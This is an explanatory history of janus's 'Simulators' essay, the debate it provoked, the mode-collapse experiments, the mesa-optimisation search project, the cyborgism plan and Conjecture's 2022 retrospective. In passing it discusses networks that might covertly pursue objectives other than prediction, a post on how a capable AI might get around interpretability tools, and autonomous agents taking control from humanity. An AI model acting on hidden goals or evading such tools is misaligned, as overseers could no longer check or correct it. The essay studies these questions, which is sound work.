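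The slogan "GPT is a simulator" made such mistakes easy. Joe Collman, another commenter, worried that people would treat it as an established fact and argue that simulators have some property, GPT is a simulator, and so GPT has that property. Whether a particular model behaves like a simulator has to be checked. janus answered that "simulator" was only a name for a broader class to which GPT belonged, like "machine-learning model". But nobody needs to examine a network's behaviour to know that it is a machine-learning model. Collman preferred the safer claim that GPT currently produces simulations.

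### Does the view add anything?

Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group now called METR, doubted that the simulator frame added much to saying that the model predicts which token would come next in its training data. She published *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs* by January 2023, describing it as rough and saying she wasn't sure anyone held the opinions she was criticising. She advised thinking more about what is in the training data and less about accurate simulation of the world.

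The two ways of thinking can lead to different answers. Suppose someone prompts a model with a description of a very expensive experiment and asks for the results. If the model simulates the world, one might expect it to give the results the experiment would really have had. But hardly anyone runs such experiments, so a document that begins this way is more likely to contain made-up results, and a good predictor would make some up too. Barnes had met people who imagined having a perfect model emulate a terminal on some computer and reading the secrets stored there. She thought a model able to do this would arrive only after AI had already transformed the world.

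She also expected long simulations to go wrong, because small errors accumulate as a model reads its own output, and the text drifts away from the model's training data. A later model might even recognise the text as a language model's output, and then imitate earlier models whose writing was in its training data.

The LessWrong post *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* (2023) gave the critics another example, a model's reviews of nonexistent films in the voices of famously truthful characters. Token prediction explains these reviews more simply than simulation does, since text that starts like a film review nearly always continues as one, whereas a simulation of an honest person might be expected to say that she hadn't heard of the film. A defender could say that the model was simulating someone who writes humorous reviews in the voice of a fictional character. This is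 probably right, but it explains the result only after the fact. Predicting which process the model will simulate requires going back to the training data, as Barnes recommended, because the simulator frame alone isn't enough.

A reply to Barnes gave two reasons to keep the simulator frame. First, the phrase "predicts the next token" leaves out that many different people wrote the tokens, which is why one should expect a model's behaviour to change so much with context. Second, many academics had taken the phrase to mean that language models were parrots with no understanding, whereas the simulator view explains how prediction could lead to a complicated model of the world and to goal-directed behaviour.

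In the comments on *Simulators*, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, turned the idea into a practical method for predicting what a base model will write. The method is to work out which real process most likely produced the text so far, and then what that process would produce next. He thought this was a good first approximation but obviously false if taken literally, because GPT can't reproduce the process that generates a list of large numbers and their prime factors. Habryka objected that this was like predicting the moves of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, by looking for the moves most likely to win, which does little more than restate what the program was trained to do.

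Habryka is right that the rule follows from the training task. It can still be useful, just as the rule about AlphaZero is useful to someone who had assumed the program played at random. In 2022 many people who wrote about alignment had much less experience with base models than janus, and some of them expected GPT to act like an agent that wanted to predict text. Readers who already thought carefully about token prediction mainly gained a shorter way to say what they knew.

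### Good predictions and bad simulations

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wanted to drop the word. In *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* (2023), he first argued that a model's output does not correspond to a single simulation of reality. His example was a prompt that began as a New York news report about the politician John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 assigned a probability of about 90% to the text coming from the satirical newspaper The Onion, but presumably could not identify which of the paper's writers wrote it. Its prediction covered all of them, along with other publications that might have printed the piece. The 0.74 in the earlier illustration is the same kind of forecast, which neither author alone would justify.

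Defenders mostly agreed and said they had always meant this. One said he thought of a simulator as covering many possible worlds, which the prompt gradually narrows down. janus had also written that a prompt's text leaves most of the process behind it undetermined. Greenblatt accepted that this was the correct reading of the essay, apologised for making such a narrow point, and said that the essay had probably improved people's thinking on LessWrong on average. He still thought that "simulation" normally means something else. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a series of posts on the safety of such systems, uses "predictor" for similar reasons, according to one of its writers in the same discussion.

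His second, more fundamental argument is that a model can have low loss and still produce unrealistic output. Suppose a good language model is modified to include a new token that never occurs in real text. The modified model gives this token a probability of 1% at every step, and writes nothing else once it has appeared. By the loss formula above, this raises the model's loss on real text by only about 0.01 per token. But when the model generates text, its chance of getting through a thousand steps without the token is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004. Nearly every long text it writes therefore contains the token and could not have come from the training data. One could also train the model to do anything at all after the token appears, and its score on real text would not change.

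A perfect predictor would not have this problem, since its output would follow the same distribution as the training text. janus had claimed that a model's output becomes harder to tell from real text as its predictions approach that ideal. But every real model falls short of it, and Greenblatt showed that a model can be almost perfect at prediction and still be very bad at simulation. He built his example by hand, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models. He noted that language models often got stuck repeating themselves in ways that people don't, but he wasn't confident that this was the same effect.

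Barnes had raised a related difficulty about the word "myopic", which people used for the idea that a GPT model works only on predicting the next token. The model's output is myopic in this sense, but training also adjusts what the network computes at an early token so that it helps with later ones. One commenter on Barnes's post cited attention heads that contribute little to the current prediction and mostly leave information for other heads to use later. This gives the model no incentive to make a worse prediction now so that a later one is easier, but it does mean that one can't infer how a network works inside from the fact that the loss scores one token at a time, as janus had acknowledged in a footnote.

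### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2023), one of the founders of the alignment field, focused on the difficulty of the task. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, published on 8 April 2023, he asked readers to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of everything on the internet, and to consider whether human intelligence would be enough to do this as well as possible.

Predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Somewhere online there is probably a list of products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. Whoever made the list only had to multiply the primes, but a predictor has to factor each product, which is extremely hard for large numbers. A scientific paper reports results that its authors observed, while a predictor has to anticipate them. A writer may spend hours on a rap verse that GPT-4 has to predict word by word, with a limited number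 of steps for each. People also make mistakes, and predicting which mistake a particular person will make takes knowledge that the person doesn't have.

Yudkowsky concluded that the training task keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. He also concluded that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do, since the task is both different from being a human and harder. He ended by calling GPTs predictors rather than imitators or simulators.

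Yudkowsky's first conclusion is sound, and janus had already reached it. "Simulators" describes a system that can predict everything as more formidable than any of the people it predicts, and under its prediction orthogonality thesis, the model's power is separate from that of its characters. Some of janus's readers, though not janus, believed that a simulator of humans must be limited to human ability, and Yudkowsky refuted that belief.

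The second conclusion concerns what happens inside the network, and the essay is less clear about this. Habryka thought Yudkowsky had identified its central error. Habryka understood a simulator to be something that works out how a system changes from one moment to the next and applies that rule repeatedly. He doubted that GPT did this when given an arithmetic problem or a difficult geography question. He expected it to do a good deal of ordinary problem-solving, much as an actor preparing for a role may read about the period and plan how to play a difficult scene.

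Charlie Steiner, who also commented on *Simulators*, said that Habryka had misread it. In Steiner's account, the text is what changes over time. Each new token is one step, and the network supplies the rule for taking it. How the network computes that rule is a separate question, and the account doesn't require the network to contain a working model of a person or of the Earth. Habryka answered that almost any system that feeds its output back into itself would then count as a simulator, and asked what the term helped anyone predict. Steiner replied that GPT is unusually easy to configure. A predictor given the first twenty moves of a game by the chess champion Magnus Carlsen can continue in Carlsen's style, which AlphaZero can't do.

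Steiner's version is easier to defend and fits most of what janus wrote. But janus also said that training pushes a model to reverse-engineer the "semantic" physics of its data, which a reader could reasonably take as a claim about mechanism. "Physics" and related words appear dozens of times in the essay, as one participant in the discussion of Greenblatt's post complained, and only the early uses make it clear that physics is a metaphor.

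Yudkowsky has the opposite problem. In his title and last line he makes a claim about what GPTs are, but his argument is about what their training rewards. A LessWrong reviewer called this a motte-and-bailey, the trick of defending a modest claim and then asserting a bolder one. Yudkowsky can't infer that a network is a predictor from its training task if the same task doesn't show that it is a simulator.

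### Models trained by reinforcement learning

The essay is almost entirely about base models, and within three months OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained further with human feedback. A commenter on Greenblatt's post pointed out that this undid janus's case against oracles, since people had trained ChatGPT to answer questions and it looked like a fairly good oracle, if not a superintelligent one. The probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens also reflect the raters' preferences, so they are no longer estimates of how often each token would follow in real text.

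Alexander thought the simulator view still held. Following an idea from the blogger nostalgebraist, he described ChatGPT as a GPT model that simulates a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Further training had rewarded this character so consistently that the model now rarely played any other. If the assistant says it is a language model, the statement is part of the role, just as a threat would be if the model were playing Darth Vader. Alexander was not wholly reassured, because a simulator that reliably simulates one agent brings back the old worries about agents with the wrong goals.

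janus had a more exact account of when the view should still apply. Developers often add a penalty to RLHF for moving too far from the base model. If r(x) is the reward for a text x and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible tuned model is

tuned(x) ∝ base(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

With β = 1, this formula has the same form as the calculation about the two authors. The base model supplies the starting weights, the reward acts as the evidence, and the tuned model is still a simulator, now conditioned on extra information about which texts to expect. janus noted that in practice developers used a far weaker penalty, such as β = 0.001, or possibly none. A penalty of 0.001 has the effect of counting the same evidence a thousand times. If two replies are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.01, the tuned model is 1.01 times as likely to produce the higher-reward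 reply at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.001. Developers also stop training well before the model reaches this optimum, so the formula may not describe the result very well.

Characters and roles may still be a good way to describe how tuned models behave, but the essay's reason for expecting such behaviour, the argument from the loss, no longer covers them. janus thought the question was important and wrote in the comments that a project at Conjecture was studying how RLHF changes simulators, using both experiments and theory.

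The models people used became less and less like those the essay described. One reviewer of Yudkowsky's post remarked that how capable a model could become from predicting human text alone was a live question in 2022 but academic by 2024, because developers now added so many other kinds of training. The debate continued, and in *Lenses, Metaphors, and Meaning*, Petillo, Herrington and colleagues (2025) concluded a series of posts that treated tool, agent and simulator as three ways to think about language models, and speculated about where in a network each mode of operation might be found.

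### Reception

The essay was popular from the start. A LessWrong moderator chose it for the site's curated posts and wrote of being less confused about language models after reading it. In January 2023, Alexander summarized it in simpler language for a much larger audience, and ended by speculating that the human self is also a character played by a prediction engine. Even he was unsure whether the view offered any insight into alignment that one couldn't get by thinking about agents directly. He suspected it might amount to an older argument for building AI that works as a tool.

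LessWrong holds an annual review in which members reconsider posts that are at least a year old. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023) ranked "Simulators" third by votes among 339 nominated posts. Habryka wrote in his review that the essay's core thesis was wrong and that he had seen many people draw confident, mistaken conclusions from it. Another member replied that he had missed the point. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the standard book on the subject in 2014, had sorted advanced AI into oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. This member argued that the leading systems of the 2020s were none of these, and that janus deserved credit for seeing this, whether or not "simulator" was the right word.

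nostalgebraist's review was the warmest, although it began with an admission that the essay had at first seemed obvious. Its value became clear later. Before reading it, nostalgebraist had noticed that many remarks about GPT sounded wrong and had needed a new argument against each of them. Now one objection, that the speaker wasn't thinking of GPT as a simulator, covered them all. The review also contained a complaint. People would agree with this objection when they heard it, and then go back to discussing GPT as if it had a single personality.

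janus reviewed the essay too, and received a $100 prize from the organisers for doing so, the same amount that Lee Sharkey got for reviewing Conjecture's post on sparse autoencoders. janus's judgement was that the essay mostly said obvious and uncontroversial things, and that those who found it controversial had generally misunderstood it. It had been worth writing because it gave people words they lacked. But janus had written it only because others insisted, had grown tired of being asked to defend it, and had not felt motivated to write much of the planned sequence. Several of the questions that the sequence was meant to take up, including how other kinds of training change a simulator, were still on janus's list of work that somebody ought to do.

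## Experiments and tools that followed the essay

"Simulators" left open how further training changes a base model, and janus returned to the question two months later. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse*, published on 8 November 2022, compares several of OpenAI's models and describes one that gave strangely similar answers. Over the next three months, janus co-wrote two more posts, one about search inside neural networks and the other about using base models to aid thinking.

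### A favourite random number

janus mainly compared davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. One prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100 and supplied the start of the reply, "Ok, the integer is". OpenAI's interface reported probabilities for the next token, so janus could read off the model's leanings without generating thousands of replies and counting them.

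An even choice would give each number a probability of just under 1%. davinci came fairly close, though it slightly favoured 42, but text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. When janus and a collaborator, Ian McKenzie, tried other wordings, the tuned model's top choice was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of about 10% to 70%, and small changes to a prompt rarely altered that choice. *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post about janus's experiments, has another example, in which the tuned model gave 63 a probability of 36%.

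People are also bad at picking random numbers, so a model that imitates them well should be biased. To avoid this bias, janus wrote prompts in which somebody reports the roll of a fair die. The tuned model then favoured the highest number on the die. It did much better when the prompt looked like a Python programming session, where its answers were more evenly spread than davinci's. So the tuned model could still produce a flat distribution, but rarely did so in ordinary conversation.

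### Answers that return to the same place

janus also asked whether bugs are real. text-davinci-002 kept replying that there was no one answer to the question, and gave most of the tokens in its reply a probability above 99%. A reader who tried the bare question got a more sensible result. The reply began with "Yes" 38% of the time, and with "There", which usually led to the evasive answer, only 36% of the time. The post had made the evasion look more automatic than it was.

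Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had claimed that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient and had found it a lawyer. janus asked for stories told by this lawyer in the clipped style of the forum 4chan, and the narrator kept leaving just as the plot got going. These endings were harder to explain. OpenAI's training examples probably contained few such stories, so janus doubted that the model had just memorised the ending.

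In another test, janus altered an answer partway through and let the model continue. According to one inserted sentence, people believed in bugs because they mistook "mere shadows" for substance. The model continued sensibly from there but ended with exactly the same sentence as before. janus called such endings attractors, and found none in the base model. A different change led the model to conclude, just as confidently, that bugs were probably real.

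Several people suggested to janus that the model was just behaving as if its temperature were lower. Temperature is a setting, *T*, that controls how varied the output is. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T*, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. A higher temperature therefore gives unlikely tokens a better chance. If tuning had only lowered the temperature, a user could reverse the effect by raising it.

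At a temperature of 1.4, the answers barely changed. At 1.9 they quickly became word salad, although up to the first nonsense word they still followed the old template. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that one token has a probability of 99%, a sensible alternative has 0.995%, and 50,000 nonsense tokens share the remaining 0.005% equally:

| Temperature | Usual token | Sensible alternative | All nonsense tokens |
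|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.005% |
| 1.4 | 94.7% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| 1.9 | 49.7% | 4.4% | 45.8% |

Raising the temperature makes nonsense likely before it gives the sensible alternative much chance of being chosen. Temperature also can't change the order in which a model ranks its options, and text-davinci-002's ranking of the numbers seemed unrelated to davinci's. janus suspected that OpenAI had built text-davinci-002 on a newer base model, code-davinci-002, but that model's ranking didn't match either.

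janus concluded that text-davinci-002 was no longer "an engine for rendering consistent worlds". A base model's story can go in many directions from the same opening. The tuned model kept arriving at one destination in spite of obstacles, which reminded janus more of an agent pursuing a goal. janus did not claim to know what the resemblance meant, and moved the sections on hypotheses and proposed experiments to another draft.

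Commenters offered more ordinary explanations. One pointed out that OpenAI wanted the model to give its best answer, and a model that thinks a claim is 80% likely should say "probably" every time rather than "yes" four times out of five. RLHF also scores each reply separately, so it can't reward a good spread of random numbers. If raters happen to prefer 97 slightly, the highest-scoring policy is to always say 97.

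Another commenter used the simulator view to explain the results, saying that tuning had reduced the model's uncertainty about which world it was simulating, so its output drew on fewer possible worlds. This is plausible, but the view could then explain either varied or repetitive output, so the experiment could hardly have counted against it.

### The correction

The post's original title was "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". On 19 November, janus reported in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* that several credible sources had said OpenAI did not train text-davinci-002 with RLHF. janus shortened the title, put a correction at the top, and told readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever janus had attributed that model's behaviour to RLHF.

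janus had discussed the model's oddities with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected to the premise. Many others had made the same assumption. OpenAI had published only a side note, which mentioned a "similar but slightly different" method using the same human feedback. janus could not remember how a guess had turned into a fact, and apologised for helping to spread it.

OpenAI soon described the method, which it called FeedME. It had fine-tuned the model on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that raters gave the top score of seven. A newer model, text-davinci-003, did use RLHF, as Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains.

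The correction affects janus's argument as well as the title. janus had suspected RLHF partly because such unfounded confidence seemed contrary to prediction training, which rewards calibration. But supervised fine-tuning normally uses the same kind of loss as the original training, on a smaller, more selective set of texts. If those texts were repetitive, a model could become repetitive by predicting them well. "Simulators" had based its case on the loss, but a model apparently trained on that kind of loss had stopped behaving like the simulator janus knew.

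RLHF may still have played an indirect part. Jan Leike of OpenAI said the highly rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few from base models, if any. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 might have learned to imitate their outputs. Outsiders couldn't check, because OpenAI had not said how it trained those models.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a March 2023 post based on work at Conjecture, reports that the newer model, text-davinci-003, did not fixate on 97 when given janus's first prompt. Across a few prompts for random numbers, the base models' answers were not consistently more varied than those of the tuned models. The post adds that ordinary fine-tuning generally lacks RLHF's penalty for moving away from the base model, so one might even expect RLHF to preserve more variety.

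The same post weakened the evidence from the Lemoine story. In six of ten continuations by davinci, the base model, somebody left within a few lines, and three of the other four continuations got stuck repeating themselves. This shows that a walkout was a likely ending for the base model too. It doesn't show that the two models were equally repetitive, because the continuations were generated at a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model's output less varied.

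A reader who had spent hours writing poetry with these models thought the follow-up measured the wrong thing. text-davinci-003 produced sentimental verse whatever he asked for, whereas text-davinci-002 could still change its style. A model can have many likely options for each word and still produce the same kind of text every time, much as a chess grandmaster has many ways to beat a beginner. The follow-up measured the uncertainty over a single token, which would miss this. Its author had tried to compare whole answers with a numerical measure of similarity, but gave up when it rated similar answers as very different.

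Two older examples also suggested that RLHF could have this effect. Paul Christiano told janus about a model that he and his colleagues at OpenAI had accidentally overtrained to write positive text. Whatever story they gave it, it ended up describing a wedding party. Usually the transition made sense, but at least once the model inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding. OpenAI had also published summaries in which an overtrained model used one template, with the same spelling mistakes, for nearly every request for advice.

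janus's observations of text-davinci-002 survive the correction, including the narrow choice of numbers and the failure of temperature to undo it. The attractors survive as well, though they rest on a handful of examples. The claim that RLHF had directly caused them does not. The name has lasted longest. *mode collapse*, an entry on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, uses it for the loss of variety after either RLHF or instruction tuning, a broader meaning that no longer depends on how OpenAI trained one model.

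### Looking for search inside a network

The essay's safety claims depended on inner alignment. Without it, a network might search for outputs that served an objective other than accurate prediction. Alignment researchers call this mesa-optimisation, a term from a 2019 paper. The paper defined an optimiser as a system that searches possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally.

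NicholasKees and janus (2022) asked in *Searching for Search* how one would recognise such a search. They published the post on 28 November and noted that they had done the work while at Conjecture. It contains no experiments, and they hoped that sharing their confusion with more people would bring them help.

The obvious definitions of search are too broad. They include an image classifier, which reduces millions of possible pictures to one label, though nobody worries that it is planning. *Searching for Search (old)*, a page of unfinished notes from the project, separates selection, which tries out several candidates and compares them, from control, which follows a single path and adjusts along the way. Control is enough for climbing a hill with one peak, because the climber can keep going up. In a maze, the first turn gives little clue about where it leads, so it helps to explore several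 routes before committing to one.

NicholasKees and janus measured a search by how far it narrows the options. Reducing 1,024 candidates to one takes ten bits of optimisation, since 1,024 is 2 to the power of ten, and the question is where those bits come from. A crude program gets them by checking candidates one at a time. People mostly get them in other ways:

- They compress the problem. Chess masters remember groups of pieces as single units, an advantage that disappears when somebody places the pieces at random.
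- They work from constraints. Almost any plan for a long journey includes booking a flight and getting to the airport, whatever the destination.

A network that searched in these ways might never represent a complete candidate solution, so a researcher looking for a list of candidates could miss the search.

The design of transformers limits what they can compute, because information passes through a fixed number of layers for each token and a layer can't run again on its own output. To evaluate positions at several stages of a search, the network would have to learn the evaluation separately for each stage. Transformers also seem to settle on a rough answer in their early layers and refine it later. A collection of shortcuts could explain much of this behaviour without any search.

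The researchers proposed training transformers on mazes or chess games, where looking ahead should help, and then examining them. They expected ordinary interpretability methods to have problems. One common method trains a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a concept in a network's activations, but a probe that appears to detect whether the king is safe might really be detecting how many pieces are left. Changing the activations directly would be a better test of cause and effect, but altering one belief without disturbing many others is hard. Since nobody knew which hypothesis to test, the researchers suggested starting with tools that record a great deal at once.

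*understanding mesa optimization using toy models* describes a later project that trained GPT-type models to solve the mazes. It lists hypotheses about whether the models search or rely on shortcuts, but does not yet report results. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argued against expecting a separate search module. By 2024 one researcher had largely given up on the question, concluding in *Searching for Searching for Search* that it was so fraught with conceptual problems that it might not be worth pursuing.

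Even if researchers had clearly found search in a model, the result would have been hard to interpret. A model may have to look several moves ahead just to predict what a strong chess player will do, which is compatible with everything in "Simulators". To show that a model was pursuing its own aim, researchers would also have had to work out what the search was for.

### How janus worked with base models

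janus started using GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, almost two years before Conjecture existed, through the text-adventure game AI Dungeon. janus soon spent hours a day with it, hoping to learn what the technology was and where it might lead. Getting useful work out of it came later.

The main tool was Loom, a program that janus developed for writing with GPT-3. Loom arranges text as a tree, whereas ordinary chat software shows one reply at a time. The user writes an opening, generates several continuations, picks one and generates more from there. Any earlier point can become the start of a new branch, so the user can easily abandon a bad continuation. Loom can also colour tokens by the probability the model gave each one, which shows where the text might easily have gone another way.

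With this method, janus produced stories whose characters work out that a machine is writing them. Scott Alexander gives an ordinary explanation in Astral Codex Ten. The model makes a mistake, such as giving a Victorian lady a mobile phone, and then has to continue a text that contains it. A human author would probably have meant the phone as a sign of a dream or a simulation, so the characters start to discuss that possibility. Much of the skill in a Loom story belongs to the person choosing among the branches. Alexander called the most striking example a "rigged demo" because janus had picked a favourite from many branches and he had then quoted the best parts.

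Choosing among continuations also makes the method useful. If one continuation in twenty contains a good idea, a single attempt has a 5% chance of finding one, but twenty independent attempts have a 64% chance. This works only if the continuations differ and the user recognises the good one. Mode collapse mattered so much to janus because a model that gives nearly the same answer twenty times is little better than one that gives it once.

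### Cyborgism

*Cyborgism*, published on 10 February 2023, set out a plan for using this practice to speed up alignment research. NicholasKees wrote most of it, and janus contributed an account of working with GPT. Leahy had coined the name, and he and others at Conjecture had helped develop the ideas. Unlike the two posts from the previous November, it has no note saying the work was done at Conjecture. The wording of its thanks to the company's staff suggests that the project was at least partly outside the company.

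The post was a response to OpenAI's alignment plan, which relied heavily on AI research assistants, with people mostly supervising. NicholasKees thought that powerful autonomous agents would eventually take control away from humanity unless people coordinated to prevent it. The aim was therefore to get as much useful thinking as possible out of language models before that happened, without making it happen sooner.

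Base models make poor assistants. They wander off the subject, lose the thread and make things up. "Cyborgism" argues that each fault is also a strength if a person is there to provide what the model lacks:

| What a base model lacks | What a person can gain from it |
|---|---|
| A steady goal | It will follow any line of thought |
| Long-term coherence | It can look at a problem afresh |
| A fixed place in reality | It can adopt any character or assumption |
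| Reliability | Its rare best ideas may be surprising |

An AI company would try to fix these faults. NicholasKees thought this was dangerous, because a model with steady goals, a good memory and a firm grasp of its situation is close to being an autonomous agent. The post raised the same objection to AI that only answers questions or follows orders, since it needs nearly all the same abilities. Under cyborgism, researchers would leave the model as it was, build more tools like Loom and train each other to use them, so that human preferences alone directed the work. The post also described much closer connections between people and models, including models tuned to individual users and prompts drawn from brain recordings, but called these ideas extremely speculative.

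The safety argument depends on the base model having no preferences that could influence the result. The post based this on the view that GPT predicts each token without trying to steer the text, which "Simulators" had claimed only for inner-aligned models. Readers also questioned whether the human would be the only one steering. Someone using Loom can choose only from the branches the model generates, and after a few hours it may be difficult to tell whether the direction came from the user or the model.

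"Cyborgism" acknowledges other ways the plan could fail. The evidence that it worked at all was mostly anecdotal. Usefulness and agency also tend to increase together, as with a missile, which becomes far more accurate once it can steer itself. And records of people guiding a model would be good training data for a model that guides itself, so the project might automate the part it had reserved for humans.

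The main risk the post raised was that researchers trying to make AI more powerful would use the same tools. It suggested avoiding public demonstrations and ready-to-use software, keeping some of the work private, and abandoning the project if the risks grew too large. It conceded that these restrictions would probably work least well if the methods were very effective, since a tool that greatly helped alignment researchers would be hard to keep from everyone else. Its partial answer was that some tools might help alignment research more because it was wordier and more philosophical, which seems a weak defence for a tool meant to help people think.

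Access to base models soon became a problem too. A commenter on the March follow-up noted that OpenAI was withdrawing code-davinci-002 and apparently would not offer the GPT-4 base model through its public interface. The research continued in training programmes outside Conjecture, according to *The Compleat Cybornaut*, an introduction from May 2023.

### Which work needed the simulator view

Of the work that followed the essay, cyborgism depended most on the claim that base models have no aims of their own. Without that claim, there is little reason to think base models are safer partners than tuned assistants. Loom doesn't depend on the claim, because branching works with any model that can continue a text in more than one way.

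Anyone could have run the mode collapse experiments by comparing a base model's probabilities with a tuned model's. The simulator view helped janus notice that the loss of variety was interesting, when many users were simply pleased that the new model followed instructions. But the expectation that a base model should spread its probabilities came from the training loss, and the simulator view had not predicted how the tuned model would behave. "Searching for Search" drew on the older theory of mesa-optimisation and would have made sense without "Simulators". None of the three posts specified a result that would have led janus to give up the simulator view.

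## How Conjecture and outside critics judged the first year's research

On 23 November 2022, two weeks after janus's post on mode collapse, Conjecture's leaders published *Conjecture*, a retrospective on the company's first eight months. Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) wrote that most of the company's efforts "have not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem".

### The standard

Conjecture's leaders expected AGI soon, so they thought alignment research had to move much faster than ordinary science. They therefore gave the company no credit for doing well for its age. They wanted results that would make people say "woah, that really works", and they measured progress against p(doom), the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. By that measure, the company had failed. It had found no new way to make networks more interpretable, and it had solved neither inner alignment nor outer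 alignment, the problem of choosing a training objective that matches what people want. AI capabilities were still advancing as fast as before.

Almost any alignment group in 2022 would have failed this test, so the overall verdict is little help in comparing Conjecture's projects. The complaints about particular projects are more informative. Conjecture's leaders rated its engineering as comparable to that of many large industry laboratories, but even that counted only as a means to an end.

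### Polytopes and "Simulators"

Leahy and colleagues judged interpretability work by whether it let researchers do concrete things they couldn't do before. They concluded that the polytope work offered a new perspective on networks but that its practical usefulness was "negligible", because it came with no clear instructions for interpreting a network better. They also thought the team had spent too long collecting feedback and polishing the paper. They had a similar complaint about a post on how a capable AI might get around interpretability tools. They said it covered the problem more thoroughly than anyone had before, but that the problem was conceptual rather than technical.

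They wrote that "Simulators" was popular and had "hopefully helped sharpen people's intuitions", but that more experienced alignment researchers, who already had deep intuitions about GPT-like models, "didn't find the framing helpful". They said the company had put months of work into a single main output when it could have run short projects to find new evidence or settle disagreements. Later posts, such as the one on mode collapse, might get closer to the alignment problem, but this line of research had progressed much more slowly than they expected.

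The retrospective doesn't name the experienced researchers or say how many there were. The claim fits Beth Barnes's doubts about the frame, but not nostalgebraist's later praise for it.

The verdicts on the two projects were about equally harsh, and both included criticism for overinvestment. But the interpretability team had already changed how it worked. It had learned more in the last two months than in the first six and was writing up several results. These presumably included the work on weight matrices and sparse autoencoders, which the company published within the next month. So the verdict on interpretability left out the result that other researchers would use most. The simulator work had no comparable set of results on the way.

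### Epistemology and the Refine incubator

Conjecture's third original direction, the history and philosophy of alignment, had passed to an epistemology team under Adam Shimi. The team asked why alignment is so hard, why it might need many different approaches, and how researchers could use such questions in practice. Its answers had shaped the company's strategy, and few others were working on these questions. But Conjecture's leaders said that how little others were doing was irrelevant, and that the team's work had mostly drawn attention to the hard problem without making progress on it.

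Shimi's incubator, Refine, had a more definite goal. It aimed to produce independent researchers with radically different agendas of their own, as Paul Christiano and a handful of others had. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), published the day after the retrospective, gives the results for the five participants:

- Two were pursuing their own research ideas, which were not radically different from established approaches.
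- One was still developing an agenda.
- One had found a neglected way to help the field grow.
- One felt unready to work directly on alignment.

Shimi scored this as zero out of five. He partly blamed recruitment. Refine had advertised on websites and chat servers popular with rationalists and effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers), so it was unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. He also wished he had started with a broad survey of existing research and exercises in finding flaws in it.

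The participants, who published about 25 posts, were much happier. In an exit survey, all five said they would highly recommend the programme and had gained more than they would have otherwise. People tend to be generous about a programme they have just finished, but alignment researchers who talked to the participants also thought they had come to understand the problem deeply.

Shimi decided against a second cohort, partly because he had come to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions. He thought it left the hardest question, what solving alignment would require, to the next generation. That might be sensible if AGI were far off or if he had no ideas, he thought, but he did have a plan. SERI MATS, a larger training programme, was also already good at producing new researchers. He went back to the epistemology team.

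The retrospective's one "bright spot" was Conjecture's help for other training programmes. Conjecture had become the fiscal sponsor of a London cohort of SERI MATS and of ARENA, a course in machine-learning skills, handling their money and administration. But the leaders noted that building up the field was not direct progress on alignment. They were less pleased with the infohazard policy, because hardly anyone had copied it and AI companies had kept releasing stronger models at the same pace.

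### Money

Critics who examined Conjecture in 2023 reported that it had raised roughly $10 million the year before, mostly from commercial investors. They counted at least 22 employees, so the funding came to about $450,000 per employee in total for salaries, computing power and all other expenses.

Conjecture had wanted to raise more money, and from different funders. Its leaders had concentrated on the established funders of alignment research, but this took much longer than they expected and kept senior staff from doing research. For a few months the company also shaped its research to be easy for funders to follow. The leaders thought this had slowed the company down, and it explains some of the polish in the research that they now regretted. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023) reports that Conjecture mostly failed to raise money from prominent effective-altruist funders, and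 that those who did give gave much less than it first asked for.

Conjecture's investors included Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, twelve days before the retrospective. FTX had also financed the Future Fund, a major funder of work on AI risk. Conjecture later said that in August 2022 it had discussed its plans with the Future Fund's team and about fifteen regrantors, people the fund trusted to give away some of its money. The collapse therefore disgraced an existing investor and removed a possible source of money.

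Leahy and colleagues wrote that money for alignment was heavily constrained even without "recent events", by which they almost certainly meant the collapse of FTX. The collapse presumably made Conjecture's position worse, but the shortage had begun earlier, and the retrospective does not link the collapse to a decision about any particular line of research.

### What the company changed

The leaders still believed that a field with so little time should make many different bets, but they decided to focus on a single unifying agenda because they had limited money. In November 2022, their plan still included mechanistic interpretability and understanding large language models, the field to which "Simulators" belonged. They were drafting a post about how this work would fit together with epistemology and building research tools. Three months later, the company announced cognitive emulation as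 its agenda.

By then janus had left Conjecture. The 2023 critics wrote that janus was two people who left in late 2022. They may have left because they saw little room for their work in a narrower plan, or the plan may have dropped the simulator work because nobody was left to lead it. The retrospective supports neither explanation over the other.

The company also replaced long research projects with short cycles of trying something, looking at the result and deciding what to do next. It planned to publish faster, even if some posts turned out to be "stupid", because interpretability researchers kept telling its staff about useful small experiments that nobody had written up. It would still keep infohazards secret.

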